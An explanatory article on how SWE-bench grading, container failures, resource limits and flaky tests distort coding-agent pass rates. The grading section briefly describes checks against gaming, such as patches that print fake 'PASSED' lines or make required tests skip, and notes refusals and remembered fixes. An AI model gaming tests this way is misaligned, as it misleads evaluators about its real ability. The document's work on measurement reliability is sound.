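# Do SWE-bench pass rates measure software engineering ability? How faulty runs and faulty grading distort the score

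## What a SWE-bench pass rate is and what it is taken to show

SWE-bench is a collection of programming problems for testing AI systems. Each problem comes from the public history of a real software project, and a system solves it by changing the project's code so that a set of hidden tests passes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023) because earlier coding tests, such as HumanEval, mostly posed self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code could solve. A system's pass rate, or resolved rate, is the share of problems it solves. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), this rate became a standard figure in announcements of new models. OpenAI also used it to track how far its models could work on their own. Both uses take the pass rate as a stand-in for software engineering ability, which is harder to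 measure.

### One task from start to finish

Projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code, keep their files and every earlier version of them in a repository. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. Contributors respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. To make a SWE-bench task, the benchmark's builders take a merged pull request and restore the repository to its state before that change.

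One such task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user found that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue contains three lines of Python that trigger the crash, along with the resulting `UnboundLocalError`, which occurred because the function tried to read a variable named `kern` before it had a value. The agent under test gets the issue text and the SymPy code from before the fix. It does not get the gold patch, the human-written fix that the project merged, or the tests added with it.

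An agent consists of a language model and an agent harness, or scaffold, which is the program that shows the model the repository, runs its commands, manages how much text it sees at once and submits its work. In a sensible attempt at the SymPy task, the agent would run the three lines to see the crash, search for `kernS`, find the path on which `kern` stays empty, edit the function and run the lines again. The trajectory is the record of what the agent read, wrote and ran. The agent works in an environment, which includes its operating system, installed packages, memory, time limit and network access. The environment is usually a container, a sealed-off bundle of software that should behave the same on any machine.

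The harness then outputs a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. A separate program, the grader, applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new. In the SymPy task, the decisive line is `assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`, which holds only if the function returns the right expression. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which helps catch patches that break something elsewhere. The patch does not have to resemble the gold patch. The reviewers in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gave the SymPy task their best marks because the issue is clear and the test covers exactly the reported case.

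`UnboundLocalError` is an exception, an error that a program raises when it cannot continue. Its name is fairly specific, unlike that of a generic exception such as Python's `RuntimeError`, which doesn't indicate a particular cause. In the SymPy task, this exception is the bug the agent has to fix, so it may appear in the trajectory of an agent that is working properly.

### The formula

For a benchmark of N tasks, the pass rate is a plain average:

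pass rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Here rᵢ is 1 if the patch for task i applies and every required test passes, and 0 otherwise. With 500 tasks, each is worth 0.2 percentage points, whether the fix takes one line or a day's work.

A zero also doesn't show why the attempt failed. The agent may have misread the bug. The container may have run out of memory, which is an infrastructure error, a failure of the machines rather than the model. Or the patch may be right and the test wrong, which makes the zero a false negative. A wrong or incomplete patch that passes is a false positive. It helps to check first whether the run was a valid completion, meaning that it ended normally and gave the grader something to judge. In the first experiments, many runs did not. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, produced a patch that could be applied to the code on only 43% of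 tasks, so it failed most tasks before any test could check its fix.

### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept the pull requests with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that failed without the fix and passed with it. After they removed candidates that would not install or run, 2,294 tasks remained. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has about 438,000 lines of non-test code, and the gold patch changes 33 lines. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks.

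That filter could confirm that the human fix passed the tests, but not that someone who had read only the issue could have passed them. OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped any task to which at least one reviewer raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the sample, mostly because the tests might reject valid solutions or the issue left out too much. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, from what remained. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 33.2% on Verified and 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if unfair tasks had been lowering them.

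SWE-bench Verified has fewer faulty tasks than the original SWE-bench but is no broader. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, counted 231 tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, and 75 from SymPy among its 500. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the tasks would take a developer less than fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. One Django task is to fix a username validator that accepts names ending in a line break. The gold patch only replaces `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break.

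Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* at the data company Scale AI to be a harder benchmark. They counted 161 Verified tasks that need only one or two changed lines, and they excluded fixes that small from Pro. Pro's gold patches average 107 lines in about four files. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are kept back by Scale AI to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of startups. Published Pro scores normally refer to the 731 public tasks. To keep the tests fair, the builders rewrote the issues, added a list of requirements to each and, where it mattered, named the functions that the tests call. The SWE-bench site also lists other related benchmarks, including a 300-task subset called Lite that is cheaper to run, and versions for nine programming languages and for issues with images.

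Scores have risen fast. The latest figures for Verified come from *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI. On September 1, 2026, it listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in the same simple harness. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. For Pro, R&D World (2026) compiled developers' own figures in June: 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5, 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Attention has begun to shift to newer benchmarks. The coding scores from the November launch that Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* are for two of these, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE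 v2. Fable 5.2 gets 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a patch is good enough to merge.

### What counts as software engineering ability

As a working definition, software engineering ability means being able to work out with other people what they want, find out why a program goes wrong, choose a fix that suits the rest of the code, make the change correctly and in a form others can maintain, and verify that it works. A definition limited to writing code that runs would be too narrow.

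SWE-bench tasks exercise some of this well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes "coding ability", meaning writing correct functions, from understanding whole systems. It presents SWE-bench as a test of the latter, in which the agent must read the issue, explore the code, locate the bug, fix it and check the fix. The tasks clearly require diagnosis. They test verification only indirectly, since an agent that tests its own work will probably pass more often but is graded only on the patch.

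A SWE-bench pass rate hardly reflects the design of a patch, and this can change which model looks best. Senior SWE-Bench, a separate benchmark from the company Snorkel, reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which adds a judge's view of the patch and the design preferences for each task. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 on basic solves, 56.8% to 46.5%, but Fable 5 leads on tasteful solves, 29.1% to 15.9%. This reversal is too large to be explained by small differences in taste between judges.

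The benchmarks do not test work with other people. Deng and colleagues note that resolving an issue usually takes much discussion among users, contributors and maintainers, but a benchmark agent cannot ask anyone a question. SWE-bench Pro's written requirements supply many of the answers in advance, which makes the grading fairer. Its builders accept that it therefore measures whether a model can carry out a detailed request and does not test its ability to clear up a vague one.

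### From pass rate to ability

An 80% pass rate shows that a system is good at software engineering only if several assumptions are all true.

1. The environment works. The container starts, it holds the right packages, and memory and time suffice. This is not a formality: Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from a research group that tracks AI progress, covers 484 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on the group's machines.

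2. The agent harness works, and gives the model a fair chance. Vals AI measured GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a bare harness that offers the model little more than a command line, and at 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The pass rate therefore belongs to the pair of model and harness. The SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent for this reason when it wants to compare models.

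3. The grader judges correctly. It passes every patch that resolves the issue and fails every patch that does not, including correct patches that look nothing like the gold one.

4. The run is typical. The same model can solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next. When OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on Verified, there were 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently.

5. The model does not remember the answer. The repositories are public, so the issue and its fix may be in the training data, a problem known as contamination. A model that recalls a fix earns the same 1 as a model that works it out.

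6. The tasks represent the work. Somebody who wants to know how an agent will do on a company's private code learns less from Django than the score suggests. GPT-5 at its high setting solved 41.8% of Pro's public tasks and 15.7% of the startup ones. Deng and colleagues blame the difficulty of commercial code. Memory of public code would open a gap in the same direction, and the two figures alone cannot separate these explanations.

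A fault in any of these links changes what the pass rate means. Crashed containers and overly strict tests push the score below the model's ability, while lax tests and remembered answers push it above. These errors can offset each other, so a believable total doesn't prove that the runs and grading are sound. If most zeros came from broken harnesses, failed environments and unexplained exceptions, a low pass rate would reflect problems with the test setup more than the model's ability. Finding out requires going through failed runs and counting them by cause.

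Evaluators disagree about whether the scores are still worth reporting. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and signs of contamination, and recommended Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation too, estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken; The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped Pro by then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Others keep the scores and attach warnings. Epoch AI labels Verified "Flawed" and has put the share of faulty tasks at 5 to 10%, yet it rebuilt its set-up in February 2026 and still publishes results. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives a model's score in more than one harness,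 next to the figure its developer reported. The scores are more reliable for some comparisons than for others. The 88 entries on the Vals AI leaderboard run from 7.8% to 97.0%, a spread too wide for an error rate like Epoch AI's to produce. But the top three are only four tasks apart, so a handful of faulty tasks could decide their order.

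## How the grader turns a run into a pass or a fail

Grading starts after the agent's run ends. For each task, the grader receives only the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch, so an agent that crashes just after writing a correct patch can still pass. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures valid completion separately from success.

SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists five stages of grading: setup, patch application, test execution, grading and reporting. The grader's source code, published in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, shows what happens when each stage fails. Some tasks never reach setup. The grader counts a task with no record as "incomplete" and a task with an empty patch under "empty patches", and it runs no tests on either.

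### Starting the container and applying the patch

The grader runs each task in Docker, a program that starts containers from stored snapshots called images. SWE-bench's images have three layers: a base with the programming language and its tools, the packages that the project depends on, and the set-up for the task. The grader looks for the task's image on the machine, downloads it if necessary and starts a container. If the grader can't find the image or Docker can't start the container, the grader logs the problem, counts the task as an "error" and moves on to the next one.

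Next, the grader copies the patch into the container. A patch is made up of hunks, which are blocks of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them as context. A header above each hunk gives its position and length. The grader tries up to four commands and restores the original code between attempts:

1. `git apply` requires the context to match the file exactly.
2. `git apply --3way` can fall back on a merge, much as Git does when it combines two people's edits.
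3. `git apply --reject` applies the hunks that fit and sets the others aside. It succeeds only if every hunk fits.
4. `patch --fuzz=5`, run with a separate program, tolerates some mismatches in the context.

If all four fail, the grader checks whether it could cleanly undo the patch, which would mean the changes are already in place. If this check also fails, the grader marks the task as an error and runs no tests on the agent's fix.

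The grader can also run on Modal, a cloud service, but that version tries only plain `git apply` and `patch`. A patch that needs the merge could therefore pass locally but count as an error on Modal.

### Running the tests and reading the log

After the patch is applied, a script runs the hidden tests, and the grader saves everything they print. If the script exceeds the time limit, the grader stops it and marks the task as an error. This can happen because the machine is overloaded or because the patch causes an endless loop.

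The grader then works out the results from the printed text between two marker lines. It passes this text to a parser, a small program written for the output of a particular test tool. The parser returns the name of each test it finds and one of five statuses, which are passed, failed, error, skipped and expected failure (for tests the project has marked in advance as likely to fail).

The grader rejects a log if the parser finds no results and nothing else shows that the tests ran. It also compares the log with the exit code, the number the test command returns when it ends. Zero normally means success. If the exit code is nonzero but the log contains no failed test, the grader rejects the log, because a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines.

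A task with a rejected log counts as "unresolved", the same status as a task whose tests ran and failed. It differs from an error only because the grader writes a result file, `report.json`, for a rejected log but not for a patch that failed to apply. For a rejected log, the file's `patch_successfully_applied` field is false even though the patch did apply, so anyone who counts apply failures from that field will get the wrong number.

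Parsers make mistakes too. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that, on one Django task, the original parser mistook the descriptive line "Tests altering of the primary key." for the name of a test and misread 55 of the task's pass-to-pass tests. A corrected parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. It also exposed 79 wrong patches by coding agents that the original grader had passed, which had raised the agents' scores.

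### Comparing each test with its expected result

Each task has a list of fail-to-pass tests and a list of pass-to-pass tests. The grader looks up each test name from both lists in the parser's results. It accepts a pass or an expected failure and rejects a failure or an error.

The grader counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as failed. According to a comment in the code, a patch that made all of these tests skip would otherwise count as a full solution. A skipped pass-to-pass test does not count against the patch, since a skip does not show that the patch broke anything.

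A test missing from the log also counts as failed, except in six JavaScript projects, where only an explicit failure counts against the patch. In those projects, a test suite that never started could look like a perfect result, so the grader first checks for signs that the tests ran.

The patch resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes. The grader internally labels a patch "partial" if it passes some of the fail-to-pass tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests, but a partial patch earns no credit. In the SymPy task from the previous section, an agent could fix the `kernS` crash and still score zero because one pass-to-pass test elsewhere in SymPy no longer passed.

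### What the report counts

After the last task, the grader writes a summary with counts but no percentage. The table gives the definitions from SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, adjusted where the code differs, and applies them to an invented run on the 500 Verified tasks.

| Count | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | All tasks in the chosen dataset | 500 |
| Submitted | Tasks with a record from the agent, even if its patch is empty | 500 |
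| Incomplete | Tasks without a record | 0 |
| Empty patches | Tasks whose record contains no patch | 0 |
| Completed | Tasks for which the grader wrote a `report.json` | 470 |
| Resolved | Tasks on which every required test met its requirement | 380 |
| Unresolved | Tasks on which a required test failed or the log was unusable | 90 |
| Errors | Tasks with a patch but no usable `report.json` | 30 |

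"Completed" here means that the grader finished its work. The agent may not have finished normally, so a completed run is not necessarily a valid completion.

The progress line may show "500 ran successfully, 0 failed" despite the 30 errors, because it counts only crashes of the grader itself as failures. When a patch does not apply or a container does not start, the grader catches the exception, logs it and continues. The reason for each error is in a separate log file, `run_instance.log`.

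The summary also counts "likely infrastructure failures" and "ambiguous failures". The grader identifies these by searching the logs of unresolved tasks and errors for certain phrases. "Cannot allocate memory" and "Could not resolve host" suggest a problem with the environment. A missing module, a timeout or the phrase "no tests ran" is ambiguous because a bad patch can also cause any of these. The labels are only a guide for people reading the logs. A labelled task still counts as unresolved or as an error, so the score does not change.

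When an evaluator repeats a run under the same name, the grader skips every task that already has a `report.json`. It therefore retries tasks that ended in an error but not unresolved ones, even if a broken environment caused the failure. It also reuses the old result for a task whose patch has changed, so the guide tells users to choose a new run name whenever they want to grade a new patch.

### Which total the pass rate uses

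The example run has a pass rate of 380/500, or 76.0%. If the evaluator left out the errors and divided by the 470 graded tasks, the figure would be 80.9%.

The official leaderboards divide the number of solved tasks by all the tasks in each benchmark, according to a 2025 SWE-bench page. Errors and empty patches therefore count as failures, just like wrong fixes.

Counting errors as failures is harsh on an agent whose containers failed to start, but leaving them out could reward an agent for submitting patches that the grader can't test. If the 30 errors were malformed patches for the 30 tasks that the agent found hardest, leaving them out would raise its score by almost five points. Dropping errors is fair only if they are unrelated to both the agent and the difficulty of the task, and the error count alone can't establish that.

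Developers have sometimes announced scores based on fewer than the full 500 tasks, as Epoch AI does with its 484. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, though later Anthropic releases use all 500. These developers dropped tasks that would not run reliably on their machines, rather than whichever tasks happened to fail in a particular run. The effect on the score is usually small. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 Mini's score would move from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks it excludes. The difference would be largest, at 3.2 points, for a model that solved all of the 484 and none of the 16.

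### Why a patch does not apply

A patch that does not apply produces the same error whether the model wrote it badly or the agent harness corrupted it. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a study of security fixes, describes two small mistakes by models. Kimi K2.7-Code included a blank line that was not in the original file, and `git apply` rejected the patch. Qwen3.7-Max left out the `a/` and `b/` that Git normally puts in front of file paths, so the command could not find the file. The study used only `git apply`, and SWE-bench's more tolerant fourth command might have accepted the patch with the extra blank line.

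The harness can also determine whether such a slip matters. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents Ark, a research prototype coding agent. During Ark's development, the model often wrote the right change under a header with the wrong line count, such as four for a three-line hunk. Ark recounts the lines and corrects the header before applying the patch. If a harness passed the model's text straight to the grader, the same answer could cause an error. Other harnesses avoid the problem by letting the model edit the files directly and using Git to produce the patch.

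Changes to a harness can also move failures from one category to another. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) tested a small model, Gemma 4 with 8 billion parameters, on ten SWE-bench Lite tasks in three set-ups. Of the 30 attempts, 20 ended as errors, 8 ended as empty patches and only 2 got a pass or fail from the tests. All the empty patches came from the two set-ups that split the work into steps, and the paper attributes them to a formatting fault between the steps. For a second run, the experimenters corrected this fault, put the relevant files into the prompt and added a filter that discarded malformed patches before grading. Patch errors fell to zero, but the filter had discarded 27 patches, which the grader then counted as empty, and the model still solved no tasks.

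Here the model does seem to have been the main problem. The experimenters tried a second model of the same size and gave it one chance to correct each rejected answer. All 30 attempts failed again, and 26 of the answers contained no patch. Someone who looked only at the error count after the filter was added would have concluded that the patches had improved.

Stronger agents rarely fail in this way. *Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2026) examined eight highly ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, using leaderboard data from January 2025. The agents failed to resolve a task 1,832 times. In 64 of these cases there was no patch, in 3 the patch did not apply, and in 5 there was no test log. The other 1,760 had test output, so most of these agents' failures have to be explained by what happened during the tests.

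### Three confirmed bugs in SWE-bench

A run can produce test output and still be graded unfairly. While analyzing the exceptions in the logs, Chen and colleagues read through 56 failures in which their software had found no explicit error message. All eight agents had failed three of the tasks for the same reason. All three tasks come from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy.

- In astropy-7606, every agent passed all the tests, but the grader marked the task as unresolved. The rule that a missing test counts as failed could produce this result if a name on the list never matched the name in the log. The maintainers confirmed the bug and fixed it.
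- In astropy-8707, the set-up of the test cases failed. The maintainers confirmed this bug as well, and a fix was in progress when Chen and colleagues submitted their paper.
- In astropy-8872, the test tool failed while it was collecting the tests, before it could run them. The maintainers had confirmed this bug too and were still working on it at the time.

Each bug affected eight results, one per agent. The three bugs together account for 24 of the 56 failures that Chen and colleagues read, but only 1.3% of all 1,832 failures. The first bug lowered every agent's score by 0.2 percentage points, since their patches had passed. The other two may have lowered each score by up to 0.4 points more, depending on how many of the untested patches were correct. All eight agents ran into the same bugs, so the effect on their ranking was probably small.

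When every agent fails a task, the task may be very hard, or something may be wrong with the task or the way it was graded. To help tell which, the grader can test the gold patch, which is the human fix, instead of an agent's patch. If the gold patch also fails, the likely cause is the task, the grader or the machine. Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's developers have repaired many faulty tasks over time, though some problems may remain.

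## Failures of the container, the machine and the installed software

A faulty environment can spoil a SWE-bench run at two points. A crash or a missing package can stop the agent before it has written a patch. When the grader then runs the tests in a separate container, a similar fault can make a correct patch fail.

The most detailed measurements come from Terminal-Bench, a related benchmark in which agents do command-line tasks such as compiling an old program or training a small model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own limits on memory, processors and time. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the SWE-bench benchmarks set no such limits for individual tasks. Resource limits therefore probably matter less on SWE-bench than the Terminal-Bench figures suggest.

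### Guaranteed memory and the hard limit

Evaluators usually run many containers on the same machine, so they have to divide its memory among them. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on groups of machines, lets them set a memory request and a memory limit for each container. According to Kubernetes' *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods*, a container always gets the memory it requests but may not use more than its limit. If the request is 2 GB and the limit is 6 GB, the container is guaranteed 2 GB and can use up to 4 GB more if the machine has it free. If it goes over 6 GB, the operating system kills the container or a program inside it, often leaving the exit code 137. If both settings are 2 GB, even a brief spike above 2 GB can end the run.

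Such spikes are normal for coding agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded memory use every second during 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench. They set no memory limits. The agent software steadily used about 185 MB, but running tests or installing packages pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. Repeated test runs can also leave memory occupied, so a later run may exceed a limit that was high enough for the first.

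### Anthropic's test of six resource settings

Anthropic found this problem when its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's Kubernetes system guaranteed each container that amount and allowed no more, while the service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily.

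Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser setting, but the success rate followed a different pattern.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
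| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect, so the change in success between 1x and 3x could easily be chance, even though going from 1x to 3x removed almost two thirds of the infrastructure errors. Anthropic found that most runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on its way to a correct solution when it hit the limit. The number of crashes therefore overstates the number of passes lost to them.

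Going from 3x to no cap cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had turned into a pass, that would explain less than half of the increase. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory. Above 3x, the extra resources were making the tasks easier as well as preventing crashes.

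The effect on SWE-bench was much smaller. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with 10 attempts at each, and the score rose with every increase. But five times the original memory raised it by only 1.54 points, so lack of memory can explain few of the failures in that set-up. It can still affect rankings, since 1.54 points equals about eight of the 500 Verified tasks, twice the gap between first and third place on the Vals AI leaderboard. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

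### Why no resource setting is neutral

In one Terminal-Bench task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing several large Python packages for data analysis. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which takes much less memory.

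Both approaches are reasonable, but a tight limit rewards only the second. A generous limit favours agents that make good use of a large machine. Which limit is fairer depends on the machines people will use the agent on. Anthropic recommends setting the guarantee and the hard limit separately, with a gap wide enough to absorb brief spikes but too narrow to change the score noticeably. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions.

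It can also be hard to decide whether a memory kill is the agent's fault. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up programs, excludes runs that an outside service or the infrastructure interrupted, but scores runs in which the agent itself used up the memory. Under this rule, an agent that ran out of memory while installing packages for `bn-fit-modify` would be responsible for the crash, even if a slightly higher limit would have let it succeed.

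### Time limits

When a run has a time limit, its result depends partly on the speed of the whole system, including the model's servers and the network. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon's AI labs found that slow responses and retries used up time the agent needed for the task. Running several tasks on one machine also slowed their downloads, because they shared its network connection.

When Gupta and colleagues removed the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores rose by roughly 5 to 10 points, though their full results range from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. Most of the increase came from a handful of tasks that had repeatedly timed out. GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by 68.8% to 62.7% with the limits but fell slightly behind without them, at 73.7% to 74.6%, although each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points.

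Timeouts can make up a large share of failures. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. After the repairs, more than half of the failed runs still ended in a timeout. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool. These figures exclude runs that ended in an infrastructure error, such as a container crash, a login failure or an interruption at the model's provider. Such errors ended about 27% of the original runs, compared with 5.8% in Anthropic's strictest setting, so the error rate in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

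A model that times out may or may not have been able to solve the task with more time. Buchanan and colleagues tested this by raising the time limit by a factor of up to 32. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a basic harness. The longer limit closed this gap, which suggests that the difference was mostly due to speed. For most models, however, some tasks remained unsolved at the highest limit even though few runs still timed out. Terminal-Bench grades whatever state the agent leaves behind, even after a timeout, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs it graded passed.

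The hidden tests can time out as well. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares an experimental harness with Codex on Terminal-Bench 1.1. The tests for the same five tasks, four of which have "swe-bench" in their names, timed out in both harnesses at every effort setting. This consistency makes the tests or the machine a more likely cause than the agent. The experimenters counted these timeouts as failures for both harnesses, so the comparison was fair, but both scores may have been too low.

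### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed its limits

Terminal-Bench's developers reset the limits for version 4.0 using Anthropic's method, which was to run the tasks with far more resources than they should need and then choose settings that did not affect the scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration experiments. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

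Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occur when the model refuses the task or exceeds its maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 still timed out occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The developers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which they say might have helped, so the set-up may still explain some of the errors.

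The developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because of unresolved quality or cross-platform problems. They now raise the major version number whenever they change the resources, to show that evaluators need to rerun their agents. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are therefore not directly comparable.

### Packages, web services and processors

An environment can stop working even if nobody edits the task. A task may download a package whose latest version behaves differently, or a test may depend on a web page that has since moved. Buchanan and colleagues call this "task drift" and found it in 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Eight tasks had faults in the environment or its resource limits, and a task could have more than one kind of fault.

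SWE-bench Verified has similar problems. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, lists the repairs that Poolside made before testing its own models:

- In astropy-8872, one of the three Astropy tasks with confirmed bugs, the container has version 68.0.0 of the package setuptools. This version triggers a warning that makes the tests fail. Poolside went back to version 58.0.0.
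- In sphinx-8475, the tests use a page on w3.org that now refuses the request. Poolside changed the task to allow for this.
- Eight tasks from Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, use the public test site httpbin.org. The site can return temporary errors under heavy load, so Poolside ran its own copy.

Poolside also found the cause of the astropy-7606 bug, in which patches passed every test but still counted as unresolved. The benchmark lists one test as `test_compose_roundtrip[]`, but the test tool reports it as `test_compose_roundtrip[unit0]`.

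Epoch AI blocks network access so that agents cannot look up the human fix. But some tests need the internet, which is one reason Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks. Evaluators who allow access can exceed the download limits of package hosting sites if they run hundreds of containers at once.

Some differences between machines still affect software inside a container. Software compiled for the x86 processors made by Intel and AMD cannot run directly on the ARM processors in newer Macs. It needs a translation layer, which can be slow enough to cause timeouts. Containers also share the kernel, the core of the host machine's operating system. In Poolside's system, one test for Tokio, a Rust library, failed even on the unchanged code because the kernel did not signal a dropped connection in the way the test required.

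Buchanan and colleagues describe a task in which a program ran out of memory because it started too many jobs in parallel. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, solved this by limiting the number of processor cores that the program could see. It also installed a package whose absence had crashed Claude Code. Z.ai raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.4% to 57.9% by changing the environments but not the instructions or tests.

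Environment faults can also raise scores. In the Terminal-Bench task `overfull-hbox`, a broken build left the tests without the reference data they needed, so wrong answers passed. After the repair, the average pass rate on this task fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

### Tests that pass or fail at random

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with unchanged code. The cause may be timing, test order or an outside service such as httpbin.org. In django-10097, the pass-to-pass tests can fail during database clean-up, even with the gold patch. Poolside ignores this error if it is the only failure and exactly matches the error seen with the gold patch.

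Rare random failures matter because a patch must pass every required test. Suppose a task has 100 required tests, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing at random, independently of the others. A correct patch would then fail about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Rerunning the tests would often correct the mistake, but the standard grader runs them only once.

### Finding the highest possible score with gold patches

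Evaluators can look for these faults by grading the gold patches before testing any agent. The share that passes is a good estimate of the highest score an agent could reach on that set-up.

Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) describes how a research group at Huawei Canada ran such a check on SWE-bench Verified. At first, 454 of the 500 gold patches passed. After the group downloaded the official container images again, 481 passed. The group suspects that the way it had originally built the images caused the difference. The remaining 19 failures came from the three known Astropy problems, flaky tests and the company network, which sends internet traffic through a proxy (an intermediate server). Tests in several projects failed under the proxy settings.

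The group then moved to machines outside the company network and graded all the gold patches ten times. Of these, 491 passed in every run, two passed in nine of the ten runs and seven never passed. On average, 492.8 patches passed per run, or 98.6%.

An agent that always wrote a correct patch would therefore have scored about 90.8% on the original set-up and 98.6% on the last one. With the new images on the company network, it would have scored about 96.2%, below the 97.0% that Vals AI measured for Claude Opus 5 on its own machines.

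These faults make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. An agent that solves 60% of Verified fails 200 tasks. If seven tasks are impossible on its machines, they make up 3.5% of its failures. An agent at 97.0% fails only 15 tasks, so the same seven would be almost half of them. On SWE-bench Pro, where scores are lower, the share is still small. Gupta and colleagues found that three of the 731 public tasks always failed on their Amazon machines, which lowered each model's score by about 0.4 points. Claude Opus 5 solved 79.5% of the tasks there, so these three account for about 2% of its failures.

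Epoch AI avoids this ceiling by leaving its 16 unreliable tasks out of the total, so a perfect agent could still score 100%. Models have solved at least 11 of the 16 in the SWE-bench team's own runs, so the problem with those tasks is probably Epoch AI's set-up rather than the tasks themselves.

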